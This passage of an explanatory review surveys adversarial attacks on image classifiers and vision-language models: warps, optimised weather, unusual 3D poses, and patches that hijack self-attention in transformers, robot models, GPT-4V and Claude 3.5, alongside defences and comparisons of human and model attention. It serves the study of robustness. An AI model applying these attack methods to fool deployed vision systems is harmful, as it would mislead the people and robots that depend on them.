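Xiao and colleagues' saliency maps are also hard to reconcile with the claim that models focus on "the broken pattern". They used class activation mapping, which highlights the regions that contributed most to a label. On an unaltered photograph of a bicycle, the map highlighted the bicycle. Nearly 90% of the warping in their bicycle example was on the bicycle, but after the attack the highlighted region moved away from it, to a different place for each target label (goldfish, dog and cat). The region that contributed most to the "goldfish" label was apparently not where most of the warping was. However, these are a few chosen examples, and such maps are only estimates.

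Training on faint noise gives uneven protection against deformations. On MNIST, stAdv still fooled noise-trained networks 28% to 50% of the time, depending on the network and the training method, while ADef fooled two such networks 7% and 20% of the time. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, noise training lowered accuracy on the grid's worst positions from 26% to 1%. The networks and limits differ, so we can't rank the attacks from these figures. Alaifari and colleagues were surprised to find that training on ADef's own warps protected networks less well than training on noise, with ADef still succeeding about half the time. They tested this only on handwritten digits.

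### Distortions that anyone can see

A warp becomes easy to see if the attacker allows enough movement. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a test called ImageNet-UA that runs each attack at six strengths, the strongest of them easily visible. One attack, Elastic, is a smooth warp like stAdv. The others change pixel values instead. Fog and Snow cover the picture with simulated weather, Gabor overlays a striped texture, JPEG alters the picture's compressed form, and the last changes pixels directly, with a limit on the sum of all the changes.

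The program optimises the weather just as it would optimise a patch. For Snow, it adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes. Random fog or snow had little effect on the classifiers, and light optimised snow caused more errors than heavy random snow. A person would see bad weather, but the placement of the flakes would be what fooled the classifier.

The test scores a classifier's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy researchers achieved by training against that attack. If a model trained against Snow averages 80% accuracy across the six strengths and the model under test averages 40%, the score is 50. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, an ordinary classifier had an average score of 14 across the six attacks. Training on faint noise of up to 4 brightness steps raised this to 42. Increasing the noise to up to 32 steps raised the classifier's score against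 such noise from 72 to 88, but lowered its average on the six attacks to 32. The best average from training on a single kind of noise was 51.

A classifier that Kang and colleagues had trained on noise seemed to resist the Elastic attack well at low strengths but failed at high ones, where the warping is easier to see. A test that used only faint warps would have missed this failure. The difference in strength may also help explain why noise training looked effective against ADef's tiny movements but useless against rotations of up to 30 degrees.

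### Familiar objects in strange poses

Unlike these changes, turning an object in space shows the camera a side that was hidden before. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) collected detailed 3D models of 30 objects found around roads, such as school buses, fire trucks and traffic lights. They drew each one on a plain background while changing six numbers, three for its position and three for its rotation. The colours, shape and lighting could stay the same.

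Inception v3 correctly labelled 83% of pictures of objects in common poses. In random poses, it labelled the median object correctly only 3.09% of the time. Distance explains some of this drop, because some of the random positions were so far from the camera that the object looked tiny. Alcorn and colleagues also note that naming an object from an arbitrary view is sometimes ill-posed. But their examples include a school bus on its side that a person would recognise at once, and the network also mislabelled real photographs they found of overturned vehicles.

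Small movements could be enough to make the network mislabel an object. The researchers started from poses that the network had labelled correctly, changed one pose parameter at a time and recorded the smallest change that caused an error. This was typically a rotation of 8 to 10 degrees, depending on the axis, or a sideways movement of 2 pixels. Many of the starting poses may already have been close to failure, since the network labelled so few poses correctly.

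Gradients helped in this search, but the graphics program did not supply them. The researchers estimated them by changing each pose parameter slightly, redrawing the object and measuring how the loss changed. Starting from the best of 300 random poses, this method produced the chosen wrong label in 92% of attempts for the median target, compared with 78% for further random tries. The targets were labels that the network had already given to the same object in other poses, so they were not the hardest ones available.

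The high transfer rates need to be compared with error rates on random poses. AlexNet, an older classifier, mislabelled 99.9% of the poses that Inception v3 had mislabelled with high confidence. But it also mislabelled 99.7% of random poses of the same objects, so choosing poses that fooled Inception v3 barely raised AlexNet's error rate. YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different collection of photographs, mislabelled 75.5% of the poses that fooled Inception v3.

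Training on odd poses helped mainly with the objects in the training set. AlexNet's error rate fell from 99.7% to 6.7% on those objects, but only from 99.8% to 89.2% on seven other objects from the same categories. The network had apparently learned what the training objects look like from all sides, without learning much about fire trucks or buses in general. One likely cause of the errors is that people usually photograph objects in ordinary positions, so collections such as ImageNet contain few overturned buses.

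Training on larger image collections helps networks recognize objects in unusual poses. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks and found that accuracy was 29.5% lower, on average, for unusual poses than for upright ones. The best network, which was trained on about 300 million images, had a drop of 14.5%.

### How people compare

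Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave people and models the same test, using 147 pictures of 51 objects, upright or rotated, on a blank background. For each picture the viewer chose between two names, so guessing would score 50%. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and twelve others for 150 milliseconds, followed by a burst of coloured noise to interrupt further processing. People also did the test with no time limit, and took two seconds per picture on average.

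| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People recognise objects in odd poses almost perfectly when they have enough time. After a 40-millisecond glance, they were about as error-prone as the networks. The researchers suggest that extra time lets the brain gather more evidence or send signals back and forth between its visual areas, which the networks in this test could not do.

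The choice of pictures put the networks at a disadvantage, because nearly half of the rotated ones were poses that another network, EfficientNet, had got wrong. The gap between networks and people was smaller on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, where the five networks averaged 80% and people with no time limit still scored close to 100%.

Similar scores can hide different mistakes. To measure this, Ollikka and colleagues used error consistency, which is the agreement between two viewers beyond what chance would produce:

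κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two viewers who each get 70% of the pictures right would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of them by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they do so on 79%, κ is 0.5. By this measure, the networks' errors were far more like each other's than like those of people who had 40 milliseconds to look. All five networks called a rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, but people mostly did not. People had trouble with a jellyfish whose outline resembles a lampshade, but the networks got it right.

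Gemini scored close to humans, so not every model has this weakness. The researchers could not say why Gemini did better. The vision-language models (which take both pictures and text) were given the two names, as the human participants were, and could check each against the picture, while the vision networks scored a fixed list of labels. This may have helped Gemini, but Claude and GPT-4o were also given the names and did worse. Different training data may instead explain Gemini's score.

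### Naming an object and judging its rotation

Recent tests often show vision-language models failing on rotated pictures. The model may misname the object, which is what an attacker wants, or it may name the object correctly but misjudge how it has been rotated.

Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, used the same material to test whether a model could name an object and recognize a rotation. In the naming task, they showed the model two pictures, the second turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and asked it to name the object from a list of seven. In a separate task, they asked whether rotating the first picture could produce the second. The second picture came from a different original in half of those pairs, so guessing would score 50%.

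| Model | Photos: naming | Photos: rotation | Sketches: naming | Sketches: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 99.5% | 94.5% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 92.7% | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 77.7% | 96.5% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 50.3% | 96.5% | 50.4% |

Qwen3-VL-8B named every photographed object but answered "no" to almost every question about rotation. GPT-5.2 did well on both tasks with photographs but much worse with written characters. When shown two pictures of the same printed letter, the second turned by 10 to 90 degrees, it recognised the rotation in only 53% of cases. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognising what an object is and handle its geometry poorly.

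*RotBench* (2025), a test in which models must say which of four rotations a picture has undergone, used a grid showing one picture at all four angles. When Qiu and colleagues supplied such a grid, GPT-5.2 recognised 98% of rotated Malayalam characters, up from 34%. But it also wrongly accepted 28% of different characters as rotations, up from 6%.

Good average scores can also hide a failure at one angle. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether commercial models could tell which way the symbols on an eye chart pointed. In its fast mode, Claude read every symbol correctly when they all pointed down and none when they all pointed up. Letting it reason for longer raised its score on the upward-pointing chart to 35%. GPT scored about 97% on that chart in either mode.

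Models have more difficulty when the object turns in space. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on turntable photographs of 73 products. On average, the models were right 88% of the time about whether an object had turned, but only 41% of the time about whether the turn was small, medium or large. On that second question, guessing would be right 33% of the time, people scored 89%, and the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 53%. Three models examined closely gave 0, 90 or 180 degrees as the exact angle in at least 92% of their answers, and did the same when they received no picture.

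The models' internal values contained some of the information about rotation that was missing from their answers. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the size of the rotation from those values, and it was clearly more accurate than the models' own answers. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) reports a related gap, in which models could recognise an upside-down image when they saw it but could not predict from the upright version what it would look like.

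These are failures of spatial judgement, which matter for a robot arm but do not by themselves help someone make a model mistake a bus for something else. The near-perfect naming scores also do not prove that the models are safe, because nobody searched for the worst angle. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers were 63% accurate under one random change and 31% accurate under the worst of 775. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) ran a worst-case search on vision-language models, using warps that imitate wrinkles in a surface, and found that the models remained vulnerable.

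## Why can a small patch outweigh the object beside it?

The printed toaster sticker changed a network's answer from "banana" to "toaster" without covering the banana. Brown and colleagues attribute this to how classifiers learn. A training photograph may show several things, but only one label counts as correct, so the network must pick out the most salient item, which can be an optimised patch. A patch's influence depends on how the network combines information from different parts of a picture.

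### Adding up local evidence

A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, slides small filters over the picture, then slides more filters over the results, and so on for many layers. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the last of these layers usually produces a 7 × 7 grid. Each of its 49 positions holds a feature vector, a list of numbers recording how strongly the filters responded around there. The network averages the 49 vectors, then computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the averaged numbers. Scoring each position first and averaging afterwards would give the same result:

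score(y) = (1/49) · Σ (fᵢ · w_y) + b_y

Here fᵢ is the feature vector at position i, w_y is the list of weights for label y, and b_y is a constant. Multiplying fᵢ and w_y entry by entry and adding the products gives the evidence for label y at that position.

Suppose a banana fills 12 positions, each giving 10 points to "banana", and a sticker fills two positions, each giving 150 points to "toaster". The other positions give nothing to either label, and the constants are zero.

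| | Score for "banana" | Score for "toaster" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12 × 10 / 49 = 2.45 | 2 × 150 / 49 = 6.12 | "toaster", about 39 to 1 |
| At most 10 points per position | 12 × 10 / 49 = 2.45 | 2 × 10 / 49 = 0.41 | "banana", about 8 to 1 |

In the first row, softmax turns the lead of 3.67 points into odds of e^3.67, or about 39 to 1. The banana fills six times as many positions as the sticker, but one position can outweigh many others in an average. A patch can also change the prediction by lowering the "banana" score, since only the difference between the scores matters.

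The example assumes that each position depends only on the pixels directly beneath it. In a real network, the filters also take in neighbouring positions, so the region that can affect a feature vector, called its receptive field, widens with every layer. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, draw on earlier work showing that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre of this region roughly like a bell curve, leaving pixels near the edge with little. The full receptive field widens in proportion to the number of layers, but the influential part widens only with the square root of that number. Going from 25 layers to 100 makes the full field four times as wide but only doubles the width of the influential part.

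A patch therefore has most of its effect near its own position, though it can also disturb the features of an object beside it. The example best fits networks designed with small receptive fields. According to *PatchGuard* (2020), an attacker must create a small region of abnormally high feature values to fool such a network.

### Unusually large feature values

Yu and colleagues found such regions in ordinary networks too. They placed a patch at random positions in ImageNet photographs, covering 5% of each, and measured the norm, or L2 length, of each feature vector in ResNet-50. After the first of the network's four groups of layers, the change at the centre of the patch was 1.05 times the average norm in an unaltered picture. This ratio rose to 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39 after the next three groups.

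They also estimated that for a patch to outweigh the object, the largest change in the final grid should be at least 2.2 times the average norm, which it was in 99.2% of the pictures. The estimate relies on simplifying assumptions, such as that the weights for the two labels are at right angles to each other.

To test whether the large values were a side effect of the attack, Yu and colleagues limited them. After each block of layers, their method caps the norm of every feature vector at a set multiple of the average norm, without changing the vector's direction. Suppose 47 vectors have a norm of 10 and the two under a patch have a norm of 150. The average is 15.7, so a multiple of 1.1 sets the limit at 17.3. The patch's vectors shrink to about a ninth of their length, and the others stay the same.

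The limit on feature values raised ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 59.6%, even though the researchers had optimised the patches against the modified network. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 76.1% to 73.3%. Large feature values therefore account for much of the attack's effect, but the patches still lowered the modified network's accuracy by about 14 points. In one case, a patch fooled the modified network on a picture of chocolate sauce. Yu and colleagues suggest that the sauce had too little texture to produce large feature values, so even the weakened patch outweighed it.

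### How a patch captures self-attention

Vision transformers combine information differently. A typical one turns each of the 196 squares in a 224 × 224 picture into a list of numbers, known as a token. It adds a class token, which collects information from the others and determines the label. In each layer, self-attention gives every token a weighted average of information from all of them:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

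αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

The model uses learned weights to compute a query q, a key k and a value v from each token. These are all vectors. Multiplying token i's query by token j's key, and dividing by the square root of the number of entries d in each, gives a score. Softmax turns token i's scores into attention weights α that add up to 1. If αᵢⱼ is 0.9, token j's value gets 90% of the weight in token i's average. "Attention" here means only this weighting. Each layer usually runs several such calculations, called attention heads, in parallel.

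With 197 tokens and equal scores, each token gets about 0.5% of the attention weight. If the token under a patch scores 5 and all the others score 0, it gets 43%. At a score of 10, it gets 99%. The patch token's value can then dominate the average for a token on the far side of the picture in one layer. A convolutional network with small filters would need many layers to carry the patch's influence that far.

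To spread its influence this way, the patch needs a key that scores highly with nearly every query. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explain why this can be easy. The queries often lie close together in one cluster and the keys in another, so moving a single key towards the queries raises its score with all of them. In a simulation with random tokens, the researchers measured how far an attacker had to change one token before 95% of the queries gave it at least 99% of their attention. A smaller change was enough when the learned weights were larger, when the vectors had more entries, or when the average of the tokens' values was further from zero.

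Trained transformers tend to meet all three conditions. In the first layer of ViT-B, the combined query and key weights could multiply a vector's length by up to 61, compared with up to 0.8 before training.

An ordinary attack can miss this weakness because, when softmax already gives one token almost all the weight, a small change in the scores barely alters the weights. In the transformers that Lovisotto and colleagues examined, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore mostly changes the information in the patch's token and does little to increase its share of the weight. Attention-Fool, the attack Lovisotto and colleagues developed, also raises the patch's scores directly, before softmax.

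They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using a 16 × 16 pixel patch in the top left corner that exactly covered one of the model's squares. The table shows how often each model was still correct.

| Model | Area covered | No patch | Ordinary attack | Attention-Fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.5% | 80.6% | 49.0% | no self-attention |
| ViT-B | 0.5% | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B with larger pictures | 0.17% | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
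| DeiT-B | 0.5% | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |

*Patch-Fool* (2022) describes a similar attack that raises the attention weights after softmax, where the gradients are small. When Lovisotto and colleagues tried its formula in their own setup, ViT-B's accuracy fell only to 17.5%.

Attention-Fool also hid objects from the detector DETR, which feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. On 100 photographs, a patch near the corner covering less than 0.64% of the picture cut the average precision of one version of DETR from 54.4 to 2.1. Against this version, the attack worked equally well when it ignored the detector's output and only redirected attention in the first transformer layer. The researchers didn't count detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the drop in precision came from objects elsewhere.

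Brown and colleagues' prediction about detectors may still hold for a patch designed only to add a toaster, but a patch designed to hide things from DETR can affect distant objects.

### Convolutional networks and transformers compared

Self-attention may make transformers more vulnerable to patches than convolutional networks are, but differences in training can obscure the comparison. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found that a single patch fooled one ResNet-18 in 51% of attempts, and in 71% after they added a second normalisation technique. For their main comparison, they therefore trained ResNet-50 with the same settings as DeiT-small, a transformer of similar size.

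In one test, the researchers damaged randomly chosen squares of each picture with 15 kinds of natural corruption, such as noise and blur. In the other, they replaced squares with patches optimised for each picture and model. The table shows how often each model mislabelled pictures that it had originally labelled correctly.

| Squares altered, out of 196 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| 32, natural corruption | 3.7% | 1.8% |
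| 96, natural corruption | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 196, natural corruption | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1, optimised patch | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2, optimised patches | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4, optimised patches | 87.2% | 100% |

The transformer, DeiT, was more robust to natural damage but less robust to optimised patches. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to self-attention. In their attention maps, DeiT gave little weight to naturally damaged squares, even when they covered the object, but extra weight to optimised patches.

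Results from other designs fit this explanation. A Mixer model also cuts pictures into squares but has no self-attention, and one patch fooled it only 31% of the time. Swin, a transformer that applies self-attention within small regions, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) found that ResNets and Mixer consistently withstood token-sized attacks better than transformers.

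Gu and colleagues also made DeiT harder to fool by dividing the attention scores by a fixed number before softmax. In the example with 197 tokens, halving every score would cut the patch's share of the weight from 99% to 43%.

A patch that fools ResNet may barely show up on a saliency map. Gu and colleagues made these maps from the gradient of the predicted label's score with respect to each pixel. In ResNet-50, a patch covering 0.51% of the picture accounted for 0.55% of the total gradient. In DeiT-small it accounted for 2.21%, though the example maps still mainly highlighted the object.

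The averaging example suggests why a gradient map might miss a patch. Adding one point for "toaster" at any position raises the average by 1/49, whether that position already gives 150 points or none. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to further changes, and a patch can supply most of the evidence even if the score isn't especially sensitive to changes in it. Gradient maps are therefore weak evidence for or against Kotyan's claim that models focus on "the broken pattern".

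The two kinds of model also differ in where a patch works best. ResNet was most vulnerable near the centre of the picture, even when the main object was in a corner. Gu and colleagues suggest that central pixels affect more of the network's features. DeiT was about equally vulnerable everywhere. The corner patches in Lovisotto and colleagues' test therefore gave ResNet-50 an advantage.

A patch aimed at a transformer works best when it lines up with the grid of squares into which the model divides the image. Moving a finished patch by one pixel cut its success rate on DeiT-small from 61.5% to about 0.3%, and moving it by exactly one square cut it to about 8%. Patches made for random positions, without regard to the grid, succeeded 47.9% of the time, still more often than against ResNet. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) describes alignment as a serious obstacle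 in practice, because an attacker can rarely control exactly where a patch will fall in the image.

*In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) reports another matched comparison, in which Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in the same way as DeiT-small in 2021 and found the two equally robust, including to patches made of textures. The type of patch may explain the disagreement with Gu and colleagues, whose patches could take any pixel values and lined up with DeiT's squares. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) still describes the evidence on which design is more robust as conflicting.

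### Tests on newer models

Later work supports the finding that optimised patches can redirect self-attention, but transformers are not always more vulnerable than convolutional networks. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) used the ten patches that Pintor and colleagues had made for three early convolutional networks. The patches cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 82.7% to 60.9%, but ViT-B/16's only from 85.1% to 82.7% and Swin-Tiny's from 85.7% to 83.7%. This reverses the ranking from the white-box tests, in which Attention-Fool cut the accuracy of a model with the same design as ViT-B/16 to 0.1%.

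Adding noise to the whole picture made the old patches more effective. With the most damaging kind of noise, ResNet-50 gave the attacker's chosen label for 30.3% of pictures, up from 7.0% with the patch alone. For ViT-B/16, the rate rose from 0.7% to 5.7%. This may be because noise weakens the evidence from the object more than that from the patch.

In *STRAP-ViT*, Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested patches on a ViT model and on DINOv2, a more recent transformer. They found that the tokens under a patch had unusual statistical properties, and that altering enough of these tokens to cover half the patch brought accuracy back to within 2% to 3% of normal. They varied the minimum number of altered tokens from two to eight, or about 1% to 4% of the total, which suggests that the attack depends on a small group of tokens.

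A token can attract a great deal of attention without causing an error. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how, even without an attack, transformers produce tokens with very large norms in uninformative parts of a picture, and these tokens receive an outsized share of attention from other tokens. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the large values stay fairly stable from picture to picture and act as a constant that steadies the attention weights. For an attack to succeed, the patch's token must therefore attract a high share of attention and also carry misleading information or crowd out information that the model needs.

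Restricting self-attention changes which attacks work. In deformable transformers, each token draws on only a few others, which the model selects with learned pointers. In *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, Alam and Alouani (2023) found that attacks on ordinary transformers did not transfer to these models. They then designed a pair of patches for deformable transformers. The first patch redirected the pointers to the second, which contained the misleading pattern.

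Vision-language models are also vulnerable to local changes. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a black-box attack using only the models' written answers. They divided each picture into 49 squares and blanked each in turn to see how much the answer changed. They then optimised noise in up to four squares, starting with the most influential. The attack was less effective when they chose squares at random.

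The researchers also tested whether the attack worked just by hiding important parts of the picture. They scored how similar each answer was to the original, with 1 meaning no change. For LLaVA-1.5, the score was 0.92 when the chosen squares were blanked and 0.54 when optimised noise was added to them instead. Two other models gave similar results, so most of the effect came from the noise.

When the attack aimed for a particular answer, the similarity between the model's output and that answer averaged 0.76 for GPT-4V and 0.77 for Claude 3.5. Both averages fall just short of the 0.8 that Ai and colleagues required for success, and both models are now several generations old. In most experiments, the attack could change each pixel by at most 16 of the 255 brightness steps, so these patches were much fainter than a typical adversarial sticker.

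In robot models, some attacks target attention directly. *When Robots Obey the Patch* optimised its patch partly to draw attention from the words of the instruction. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) presents a patch that takes the attention a model normally gives to the robot's own arm. In its example attention maps, an earlier attack split the attention between the arm and the patch, while the new one drew it entirely to the patch.

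Such attacks may transfer when models represent pictures in similar ways. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, a linear formula predicted about 65% of the variation in one robot model's visual features from those of another. But *Attention Hijacking* (2026), whose attack alters images to redirect attention in vision-language models, reports weak transfer between models. One explanation it offers is that the attack is tuned to one model's attention patterns, and other models' patterns may be quite different.

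## Do people and models look at the same parts of an image?

Kotyan uses "focus" in two senses when claiming that people focus on the object while models focus on "the broken pattern." The word usually refers to where a person's eyes rest, but for a model it can only refer to which parts of the picture affected its answer. Researchers draw both as heatmaps and measure how well they match.

### Fixation maps and saliency maps

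People see sharply only in a small area at the centre of their gaze, so they move their eyes around a scene and pause at the parts they want to see well. Psychologists call these pauses fixations. Researchers record them with an eye tracker and blur the recorded points into a fixation map, often giving longer pauses more weight.

A fixation map is an imperfect record of what someone used to recognise an object. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, point out that people can take in the gist of a scene without moving their eyes. They may also look where they expect an object and not find it. People tend to look at faces even when the faces are irrelevant to the task. Some researchers instead ask people to mark the important regions by hand, which avoids these problems but assumes that people know which regions they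 used.

A convolutional network applies its filters to the whole image. As Müller and colleagues note, it therefore processes the dark areas on its saliency map as much as the bright ones, but the dark areas contribute nothing to the label. On a human fixation map, a dark area is one that nobody looked at closely. Self-attention weights differ from both kinds of map, and a high weight need not affect the label.

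### How Grad-CAM draws its map

Grad-CAM is one of the best-known ways to make a saliency map for a convolutional network. It uses the grid of filter responses in a late layer, such as the 7 × 7 grid at the end of ResNet-50. For a label c, it first gives each filter k a weight:

α(k) = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y(c)/∂A(k, i, j)

Here y(c) is the label's score, A(k, i, j) is how strongly filter k responds at row i and column j, and Z is the number of positions in the grid. The weight is the average rate at which the score would rise if the filter responded more strongly. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted responses at each position and replaces any negative total with zero:

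G(i, j) = max(0, Σ α(k) · A(k, i, j))

Suppose two filters have weights of 2 and −1. Where they respond with 3 and 1, the map's value is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Where they respond with 1 and 4, the total is −2, so the map's value is 0. The program then enlarges the grid to the size of the picture.

Grad-CAM can find a patch that a plain gradient map would miss, because its formula multiplies each weight by the response. In the earlier averaging example with the banana and the sticker, the Grad-CAM map for "toaster" would highlight only the sticker.

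### Scoring the match

To compare two maps, researchers usually scale each so that its values add up to 1. One simple score, histogram intersection, is the sum of the smaller value at each position. It is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap. The table compares three model maps with a human map that has most of its weight in the top left quarter of a picture.

| Map | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Overlap with people | Correlation with people |
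|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |
| Model, peak in the same quarter | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Model, peak in the opposite quarter | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.33 |
| Model, flat | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.55 | undefined |

For the first model map, the smaller values are 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9. For the second, they are all 0.1 and add up to 0.4, even though the map's peak is in the wrong place. A flat map, which favours no part of the picture, would overlap more than the second map does. Correlation measures whether the two maps rise and fall together, so it is negative for the map with the misplaced peak.

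### Comparisons on ordinary pictures

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared models' saliency maps with records of people's eye movements for images of birds and faces and for chest X-rays. They used a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and Vision Mamba, which processes the squares of an image in sequence. The models learned only from labels, not from gaze data, so any match with people's eye movements arose without training for it.

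Models whose maps matched human gaze more closely were not always more accurate. On the X-rays, Vision Mamba's maps were the most similar to a radiologist's gaze, at about 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was the least accurate model, labelling 63.6% of test pictures correctly. The transformer scored 0.48 for similarity and labelled 81.3% correctly. With most of its layers frozen during training, its similarity rose to 0.65 and its accuracy fell to 73.8%.

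The correlation between Vision Mamba's maps and the radiologist's gaze was −0.01. Stefani and colleagues conclude that the model found the right region but not which parts of it mattered most. Another possible explanation is that both maps were broad, since two broad maps overlap a good deal even if their peaks are unrelated. The results also depended on the method used to draw the map. For ResNet-50 on X-rays, one similarity score varied about five times as much from image to image with Grad-CAM as with Score-CAM, a related method.

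The result also depends on how researchers measure human attention. Müller and colleagues recorded where people naturally looked while categorising pictures, and also asked them to indicate the relevant areas with their eyes and by hand. For pictures of single objects, the areas selected by hand matched the Grad-CAM maps best. For indoor scenes, natural gaze matched them worst. For landscapes, all three methods matched them equally poorly. Earlier comparisons they review usually found little similarity, with people's attention concentrated on a few areas and the networks' attention more spread out.

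### Whether people look at the object

People often look at the object in a photograph, partly because they tend to look at the middle. Sirotkina (2026), in *Human versus Computer Vision*, tested programs that predict gaze against records from 27,384 viewers. One set came from 2,993 American adults who looked at news pictures at home while a webcam tracked their eyes. A program's score was how often it ranked a place where someone had looked above a randomly chosen one, so guessing would score 50%.

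A blank map that favoured the centre scored 71.5%, more than the best program's 69.2%. Sirotkina then removed the centre's advantage by taking the comparison points from where people looked in other pictures. The best program's score fell to 54.3%, and even a map made from other people's gaze on the same picture scored only 54.7%. Webcams measure gaze imprecisely, and content seemed to matter more in a laboratory collection of natural scenes, where the centre map scored 82.8% and other people's gaze 91.2%. Photographers often put the main object near the middle, so a fixation there may reflect interest in the object, habit or both. A patch in a corner is at a disadvantage because people tend to look there less.

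The meaning of a scene also affects where people look. *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2025) used pairs of pictures in which a small alteration greatly changed what seemed to be happening. People who viewed the pictures freely tended to look at the people and objects whose removal would most change the interpretation, rather than at the most eye-catching regions. Their eye movements resembled those of people describing the scene, but not those of people counting or searching for objects. Kotyan's phrase "object of interest" fits this result if the interest depends on the viewer's task.

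### Where attacks change the picture

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks alter the features that people use. To locate those features, they used maps from ClickMe, a project in which people highlighted the parts of objects that help with recognition, such as animals' faces and the wheels of cars. For each of 283 models and 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they searched for the smallest noise, measured by its L2 norm, that would change the model's label. The noise could fall anywhere in the picture.

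They then calculated the rank correlation between the strength of the noise in each part of the picture and the importance people gave that part. A value of 1 would mean the noise was strongest exactly where people found the picture most informative, and 0 would mean no relation.

More accurate models took larger changes to fool, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and the size of the noise. But the noise for these models also matched the features people use less closely. For MixNet-L (79.0% accurate), the average correlation between the noise and the human maps was 0.38. For the most accurate model, an EVA transformer (89.6%), it was −0.15, so the noise tended to be slightly weaker in the parts that people found important.

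This supports the idea that people and models, especially accurate models, rely on different parts of a picture. It doesn't show that models focus on a "broken pattern", because the noise, unlike a patch, wasn't confined to one region. Linsley and colleagues add that visible noise may still seem harmless to people if it doesn't alter the important features.

### Training models on human attention

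One remedy is to train models to use the features that people use. Linsley and colleagues trained 14 models with the neural harmonizer, which adds a penalty to the usual loss for wrong labels. This penalty grows with the difference between the model's gradient map and the ClickMe map for the same picture. The harmonizer compares the maps at several levels of blur, so the model has to match both broad regions and finer details.

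Successful attacks on these models concentrated on the features that people use. In a photograph of a monkey, for example, the noise distorted only the face. Linsley and colleagues argue that people would notice such an attack more easily, and that it would affect their recognition as well as the model's. A harmonized ResNet-50 withstood less noise than one with adversarial training (an average L2 size of 14.7 against 24.0), but it was 14 percentage points more accurate on ordinary pictures.

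In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) trained only the self-attention weights of a vision transformer on SALICON, a large collection of human attention maps. The maps come from people moving a mouse over blurred pictures, a substitute for tracking their eyes. As a control, Knights trained a second copy of the model on the same maps paired with the wrong pictures.

The first copy matched the human maps better than the control on all five measures, without losing accuracy on ordinary, corrupted or unusual photographs. It also developed a slight bias towards small objects, as people have, whereas the original model had been biased towards large ones. But most of the difference from people remained. Human attention was more concentrated than the original model's, and the training closed only about a tenth of that gap.

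The equivalent training lowered the correlation between a ResNet-50's saliency maps and the human ones from 0.39 to 0.11, and lowered the model's ImageNet accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights suggests that the transformer did better because its self-attention weights are separate from the layers that hold most of its knowledge about objects. These tests used natural corruptions such as fog and compression, so they don't show whether the transformer would resist a patch any better.

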